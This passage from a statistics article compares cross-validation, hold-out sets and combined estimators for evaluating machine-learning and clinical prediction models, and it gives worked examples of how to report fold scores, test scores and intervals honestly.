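When no new data are available, analysts must decide whether to set aside part of their existing data for testing. Critics such as the statisticians Ewout Steyerberg and Frank Harrell consider splitting the data wasteful and unstable. Harrell also co-wrote the article by Collins and colleagues, which explains these objections. In a small dataset, the split leaves too few cases to build a good model and too few to test it. In a very large one, they argue, a model overfits so little that its score on its own training data is already accurate.

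They illustrate this with 20,207 trauma patients, of whom 3,089 died within 28 days. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, fitted a logistic regression to 70% of each sample and tested it on the rest. A sample of 200 leaves 60 patients for testing, with only about nine deaths among them. In small samples, the test AUCs varied widely and averaged below 0.815, the value for a model built on all the patients. Part of that shortfall is real, because a model built on 140 patients predicts less well than one built on all of them.

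The bootstrap estimate came closer to 0.815. In this method, the analyst trains a model on a resampled copy of the dataset and scores it on both the copy and the original. The difference estimates the optimism in the training score. Collins and colleagues recommend repeating this at least 500 times. The analyst then subtracts the average difference from the training score of the model built on all the data. Collins and colleagues expect k-fold cross-validation to do about as well.

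Their argument about large datasets depends on the type of model. It works for a regression with 14 predictors, but a neural network that can memorize random labels may score perfectly on any training set it can memorize, however large. Collins and colleagues accept split samples for deep learning if resampling would take too long and both parts are very large.

Brun, Xu and Dougherty (2007), in *Which Is Better*, compared the two approaches directly. They asked which one lets an analyst promise a lower error rate with 95% confidence. If the true error is roughly normally distributed for a given estimate, the average promise is

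expected true error + 1.645 × average standard deviation of the true error, given the estimate

Holding out more cases can reduce the second term but increases the first, because the model has less training data. In simulations with four types of classifier, and in a model based on 295 breast cancer patients, using all the data for training always gave a lower bound than holding cases out. Leave-one-out was generally the weakest of the methods that used all the data, but it did better than the hold-out set.

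In the example, sampling noise is about 5.6 points for a score on 40 held-out cases and 2.5 for the five-fold average. If models trained on different datasets also vary by 3 points, the average will typically be √(2.5² + 3²), or about 3.9 points, from the accuracy of the final model. This suggests that an analyst who uses all the data gets both a better model and a better estimate of its accuracy.

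Error estimates from small datasets can still be poor. Dougherty and Dalton describe an experiment on data from 295 breast cancer patients. Each of its 10,000 repetitions built a classifier from 50 patients, estimated its error by leave-one-out cross-validation and measured its actual error on the other 245. The estimates varied widely and had almost no relation to the actual errors. Dougherty and Dalton call such estimates worthless and argue that a small study needs prior knowledge about the population to support its claims.

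The main argument for a locked test set is that real analysts make choices along the way. Brun and colleagues simulated analysts who follow a fixed procedure, so their result does not address this argument. Roth would enforce a single use of the test data with software that refuses a second evaluation in the same session. But Collins and colleagues point out that analysts who dislike the result can make another random split. A lock is therefore most convincing when somebody else holds the test labels, as Kaggle does.

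A small locked set also catches only large errors. With 40 cases locked away and cross-validation on the other 160, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. Inflation from the analysts' choices would have to reach about 12 points to stand out clearly. Nested cross-validation on all the data is better for 200 cases and a procedure that runs entirely in code. A locked set makes more sense if the analysts expect to make many decisions by hand, and especially if they can spare several hundred cases.

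### Current clinical guidance

Collins and colleagues (2024) recommend building a clinical model on all the available data, evaluating it by bootstrap or cross-validation, and leaving out whole hospitals or regions in turn where the data allow. They say tests on outside data should usually follow in separate studies, each targeting a particular group of patients. They call it outdated for journals to reject new models that lack an external test, because the policy encourages authors to present a convenient or undersized sample, or even a random split, as external validation.

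Under TRIPOD, the reporting guideline for such studies, authors should describe every step of model building and the method of internal validation, and explain how they arrived at the sample size. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the guideline to cover machine learning as well as regression.

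## Combining and reporting the two scores

Both scores are useful for stating the accuracy of one particular fitted model. Suppose a clinic has installed f_5, the model trained on folds 1 to 4, and wants to know how often it will be right. The 92.5% comes from f_5's own predictions, but on only 40 cases. The 85.0% covers 200 cases, including those 40, but other models predicted the remaining 160.

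Pan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance*, combine the two scores by moving the held-out score towards the cross-validation average. The size of the adjustment depends on how much the fitted models really differ in accuracy.

### The estimator

The method borrows the random-effects model from meta-analysis, where researchers pool trials whose true effects may differ. Each split of the data takes the place of a trial. For split k, let t_k be the true accuracy of the fitted model and s_k its score on the held-out cases. The model has two levels:

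t_k ~ N(m, τ²)

s_k ~ N(t_k, σ²), given t_k

Here N(m, τ²) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². The standard deviation τ measures how much the models' true accuracies differ, and σ is the sampling noise in one score. Models that share most of their training cases tend to have high or low accuracy together, but this isn't a problem because a shift common to all the models changes m but not τ.

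For the model from split 0, the combined estimate is

(s_0/σ² + m̂/τ²) / (1/σ² + 1/τ²)

where m̂ is the cross-validation average, including s_0. The same formula is easier to interpret in this form:

m̂ + w(s_0 − m̂), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If all the models are equally good, τ and w are zero and the estimate is the average. If the models differ by much more than the sampling noise, w is close to one and the estimate stays near the held-out score.

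Analysts can estimate τ from the scores themselves. On average, the squared difference between two scores is 2τ² plus the sampling variance of each, minus twice their covariance, which Pan and colleagues assume is zero when the two test sets share no cases. They subtract the sampling terms from each squared difference, average over all pairs of splits and halve the result. They also give formulas for the covariance when random splits overlap, including one for the AUC. The estimate of τ² can be negative if the scores vary less than expected from sampling noise alone. In that case, they suggest running more splits, or setting τ to zero and reporting the average.

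The weighting formula treats m and τ as known, so it gives no usable interval when the estimate of τ is zero. A second, Bayesian version puts vague priors on both and simulates from the resulting distribution of t_0, which gives an interval as well as an estimate.

### Applying it to fold 5

The five fold scores in the example have a variance of 31.25 squared percentage points. The sampling variance of each score is the accuracy times the error rate, divided by 40, and these five variances also average 31.25. The estimate of τ is therefore zero, and the combined estimate for f_5 is 85.0%. On this evidence, f_5 is no better than the other four models, and its high score is sampling noise.

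Five scores are weak evidence for that conclusion. They are also compatible with a τ of up to about 15 points, although models that share three-quarters of their training cases rarely differ that much. The table shows how the answer depends on τ. Its last column gives the standard deviation of the estimate's error under the model, including uncertainty in the average.

| True spread between models, τ | Weight on the 92.5% | Combined estimate | Typical error |
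|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 85.0% | 2.5 points |
| 3 points | 0.22 | 86.7% | 3.4 points |
| 5.6 points | 0.50 | 88.8% | 4.3 points |
| 10 points | 0.76 | 90.7% | 5.0 points |

These figures use the sampling variance averaged over the five folds. The published weighting formula uses only the chosen fold's variance, which is smaller for a high score. At 92.5%, the standard deviation is 4.2 points, compared with 5.6 from the averaged variance. With a τ of 3 points, the published formula would give fold 5 a weight of 0.34 and an estimate of 87.6%. Averaging the variances is safer because the published formula gives a score more weight for being high. Pan and colleagues recommend averaging for their Bayesian version.

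The model also shows when one of the two scores would do on its own. As an estimate of t_0, the held-out score has an error variance of σ². The average over k folds has an error variance of

τ²(1 − 1/k) + σ²/k

This is smaller than σ² whenever τ is smaller than σ, for any number of folds. With 40 test cases, the average is the better estimate of f_5 unless the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies is above 5.6 points. With 400, that threshold would fall to 1.8 points.

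### Simulations and a test on bicycle hire

Pan and colleagues tested the method on simulated datasets of 150 cases with 50 features, four of which affected the outcome. They fitted a LASSO regression on part of each dataset and scored it on the rest, then did the same with 39 more random splits of the same size. They repeated this 299 times for each of several test set sizes. The average came closer to the fitted model's true error than the held-out score did when the test set was small, but the held-out score came closer when the test set was large and the training set therefore small. Both versions of the combined estimate did about as well as the better of those two scores, or slightly better.

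They also tried it on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle hire scheme. In each of 299 repetitions, they drew 300 records for the study and kept the other 17,079 to measure the true error. A random forest predicted the number of bicycles hired in each hour. The combined estimates had a clear advantage with 80 training and 220 test records:

| Estimate | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Held-out score | 2,050 |
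| Average over splits | 2,040 |
| Weighting formula | 1,940 |
| Bayesian version | 1,925 |

The forest's squared prediction error, the quantity being estimated, was about 17,665. The best method missed it by 10.9% on average and the held-out score by 11.6%, so the improvement in accuracy is small. The practical benefit is that analysts do not need to know beforehand which of the two scores to trust.

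Nominal 95% intervals from the Bayesian version contained the true error 93% to 96% of the time on the bicycle data. In the simulations with squared error, they did so 89% to 95% of the time, and coverage was 85% to 93% in a similar simulation with the AUC. In a small study that reports the AUC, such an interval will probably be somewhat too narrow.

All of this assumes that the analysts did not pick the split for its score. If they did, weighting removes only part of the bias. If the five models in the example were equally good and the analysts reported the highest fold, the raw score would be 6.6 points too high on average and the weighted estimate about 1.3 points too high. The remaining bias arises when the scores are widely spread by chance, which makes τ look larger than it is. Weighting does not help if the analysts tried several shuffles and kept the most flattering one, because the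 average is then too high as well.

### Choosing a design

Few studies need two scores that share test cases. Analysts can avoid the overlap by deciding, before splitting the data, whether their claim will be about a training procedure or one fitted model. If it is about a procedure, or if they will refit on all the data, cross-validation alone is the natural choice. To vouch for one fitted model, they need test cases that played no part in building it, preferably more than 40.

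The number of independent cases then limits the choice of design. Baygin and colleagues suggest the designs in the table below and describe their ranges as working guides rather than universal thresholds. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 85% on a hold-out set containing one-fifth of the cases.

| Independent cases | Suggested design | Margin for a one-fifth hold-out |
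|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Repeated stratified five-fold cross-validation | More than 15 points |
| 100 to 1,000 | Repeated five- or ten-fold cross-validation, nested if there is tuning | 16 to 5 points |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | One run of five or ten folds, or an untouched hold-out set | 5 to 1.6 points |
| Over 10,000 | One locked split into training, validation and test data | Under 1.6 points |

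If the model will be used on new people or sources, the count should be the number of people or sources in the data. 600 brain recordings from 30 people therefore count as 30 and belong in the first row.

Leave-one-out offers little benefit for its extra computation, even in the smallest studies, where training on nearly all the data may seem attractive. Baygin and colleagues compared it with ten-fold cross-validation on 100 simulated studies of 80 cases each. For a stable linear classifier, the standard deviation of estimated accuracy across studies was 5.5 points with leave-one-out and 6.0 with ten folds. For a decision tree, it was 8.8 points with leave-one-out and 7.5 with ten folds. Leave-one-out also took 80 training runs instead of ten.

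*Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025) treats fold size as a trade-off between the accuracy of the model and the certainty of the evaluation. It recommends small test folds when the outcome contains little irreducible noise or the model is complex and needs a lot of data, and larger ones when the noise is high or the model is simple. An analyst should choose the fold size before seeing any scores, since trying several sizes and keeping the best result is another form of selection.

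Plain cross-validation is enough when nothing is tuned. If a program does the tuning, nested cross-validation is needed. If people make many choices by hand, they need a locked hold-out set, provided the dataset is large enough.

Nested cross-validation can take too long for a neural network. The search over ten settings described earlier takes 306 training runs, including those for the final model, or about 25 days at two hours per run. Using three inner folds instead of five reduces this to 186 runs, or about 16 days. Shortening the list of settings saves more time and also reduces the risk of picking one that scored well by luck.

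If even that is too slow, the analysts have to tune on a single validation set. *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2026) compares this with tuning by cross-validation on small sets of medical images. Cross-validation gave much more reliable estimates of later test performance, though this advantage shrank as the datasets grew. The final models performed about equally well on test data either way. Since the extra computing time improves the estimate but not the model, a team with a sound test set can reasonably do without cross-validation.

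Analysts who can do more runs should first stratify the folds, which requires no extra runs. In experiments by Eve and colleagues on tissue images with balanced classes, stratifying halved the variance of a single split for a network that had barely learned the task, but made almost no difference for three others. Analysts can then use the group's redundancy measure to judge whether further splits are worthwhile, but it needs about 20 labelled cases to be reliable.

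New data are necessary when the claim extends to another hospital, period or group of people, however large the original study was. When a model is built on a large pretrained network, the pretraining data may already contain some of the test cases or close copies of them, and no later split can remove this overlap. Baygin and colleagues advise authors to document the pretraining sources and check for overlap. The simplest protection is to use test cases that did not exist when pretraining ended.

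For the 200 cases in the example, nested cross-validation and a refit on all the data would be a sensible plan. This gives no separate test score, so the report should not imply that there was one.

### What to report

The details that readers need depend on the design.

| Item | Cross-validation alone, repeated or nested | Locked hold-out set | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case counts | Cases in each fold, by class, and the number of people | The same, plus the hold-out cases by class | Cases by class, source and date |
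| Scores | Every fold score, the average, and the averages of any repeats | Fold scores from the remaining data, and the number correct in the hold-out set | Number correct, overall and for each source |
| Interval | The method, and whether it covers the procedure or the fitted models | The method for each score | The method, and how it allows for several cases per person |
| Tuning | The settings tried and the folds that decided between them | The same, and confirmation that the hold-out cases had no part in it | The date on which the team fixed the model |
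| Released model | Usually a refit on all the data, which has no direct test | The tested model, or a refit that nobody has tested | The exact version tested |
| Times scored | Complete runs, including any that the team discarded | Every time anyone saw a hold-out score | Every time anyone saw a test score |

The last row is the easiest to leave out. Baygin and colleagues imagine a team that makes 50 choices by looking at the same 200 test cases. The winning pipeline scores 92.0% on those cases and 86.0% on 200 untouched ones. Luck alone can explain almost all of this gap, because the best of 50 independent scores on 200 cases would average about 91% even if every pipeline had a true accuracy of 86%. Readers can allow for this if they know that the team looked 50 times, but they can't infer that from the 92.0% alone.

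Authors should also say how they combined the folds. Baygin and colleagues give an example where accuracy is 90% on a fold of 10 cases and 80% on a fold of 90. The plain average is 85%, but the models get only 81 of the 100 cases right.

If the report compares two methods, the interval should be for the difference between them. Baygin and colleagues take 50 paired results from repeated ten-fold cross-validation, with an average difference of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4.0. An ordinary t-test gives a p-value of 0.00006, and the Nadeau-Bengio correction raises it to 0.09. Eve and colleagues found that running more splits made it easier to rank two algorithms correctly but did not make a significance test within one study more likely to detect the difference.

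### Rewriting the example

The published report gives "cross-validation accuracy 85.0%, test accuracy 92.5%". What it should have said depends on where the 92.5% came from. If the analysts named fold 5 in advance but included it in the average, an accurate version would be:

> Five-fold cross-validation on 200 cases gave an accuracy of 85.0% (170 correct; 95% Nadeau-Bengio interval 74.6–95.4%). Accuracy on each fold of 40 cases ranged from 77.5% to 92.5%. The study had no separate test set.

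The score on fold 5 needs no sentence of its own unless the team releases f_5. The report could then add:

The released model was trained on folds 1 to 4. It was correct on 37 of the 40 cases in fold 5 (92.5%; 95% Wilson interval 80.1–97.4%). The cross-validation average includes these 40 cases. Weighting the two scores gives an estimate of 85.0% for this model.

Now suppose that the analysts set the 40 cases aside before cross-validation, and that the models in the cross-validation of the other 160 got 133 right. The two scores then have no test cases in common, and "test" becomes a fair word if the report explains it:

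> Five-fold cross-validation on 160 cases gave an accuracy of 83.1% (133 correct). The team trained the released model on all 160 cases and tested it once on 40 hold-out cases from the same hospital, none of which had been used in training or tuning. The model got 37 of the 40 right (92.5%; 95% Wilson interval 80.1–97.4%).

If the team refitted the model on all 200 cases before releasing it, the third sentence would have to describe the tested model as an earlier version.

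The last possibility is that the analysts looked at all five scores and picked the highest. The 92.5% can then appear only as the top of a range:

> Five-fold cross-validation on 200 cases gave an accuracy of 85.0% (170 correct; 95% Nadeau-Bengio interval 74.6–95.4%). The best fold scored 92.5% and the worst 77.5%. The study had no separate test set.

This is almost the same as the first version because the data support the same claim in both cases. If the team also releases f_5 because of its high score, the report should say so and give 85.0% as the expected accuracy.

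A results table for a study whose analysts refit on all the data could look like this:

| Result | Cases | Accuracy | 95% interval | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation average | 200 | 85.0% | 74.6–95.4% (Nadeau-Bengio, t) | The procedure, with 160 training cases |
| Folds 1 to 5 | 40 each | 77.5%, 85.0%, 82.5%, 87.5%, 92.5% | Omitted | One discarded model each |
| Released model, refitted | 0 | Not tested | None | The model for actual use |

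The row for the released model prevents a reader from taking any of the other figures as a direct test of it.

### Comparison with published checklists

General guidance covers most of these items. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for studies that draw scientific conclusions from how well a model predicts. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, the social sciences and health research agreed on it, and *Science Advances* published it in May 2024. Authors should state whether they used cross-validation, a hold-out set or an external test set, and how many cases of each class each split contained. They should also explain how they selected and tuned the model, kept related cases together, and estimated uncertainty.

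Two guides from 2026 are more specific about scores. Baygin and colleagues list 14 items, each with a warning sign for reviewers. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) asks for the number of cases, a 95% interval and the method used to calculate it, the unit resampled, and whether the results were pooled or averaged. The table compares how the three lists cover what a reader of the example would need to know.

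| Information | Kapoor and colleagues | Baygin and colleagues | *Performance metrics in machine learning* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of each class | In every split | In every split | In the test set |
| How the authors calculated the interval | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation or standard error | Implied | Yes | Implied |
| Which data guided tuning | Yes | Yes | For the threshold only |
| How often the team scored the test data | No | Yes | No |
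| Which fitted model the team releases | No | No | No |
| Whether the two scores share test cases | No | No | No |

The analysts in the example could therefore complete any of the three without stating that the 40 test cases are also in the average. The closest safeguard is one of the warning signs from Baygin and colleagues, a best cross-validation score that is also reported as the final performance. It applies if the analysts picked fold 5 for its score, but not if they named it in advance.

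The 2024 checklist for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, quoted by Recht (2025) in *standard error of what now*, has stricter wording on error bars. Authors must name the source of variation that their error bars capture, such as the train/test split or the initialization, and make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. An author who followed this and reported "85.0 ± 5.6" would have to say what the 5.6 is.

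Checklists seem to change what authors provide. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. A year later, after the conference introduced a checklist that recommended but did not require supplying code and data, more than three-quarters did. Other things may also have changed that year, and a test score can be invalid even when the code is supplied.

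A promise to share material later is a poor substitute for publishing it with the paper. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93% of those authors did not provide it. In the example, a file published with the paper would need only 200 rows, each with a case number, a fold number, the correct label and the model's prediction. A reader could use it to recalculate every fold score and see that the "test" cases were fold 5.
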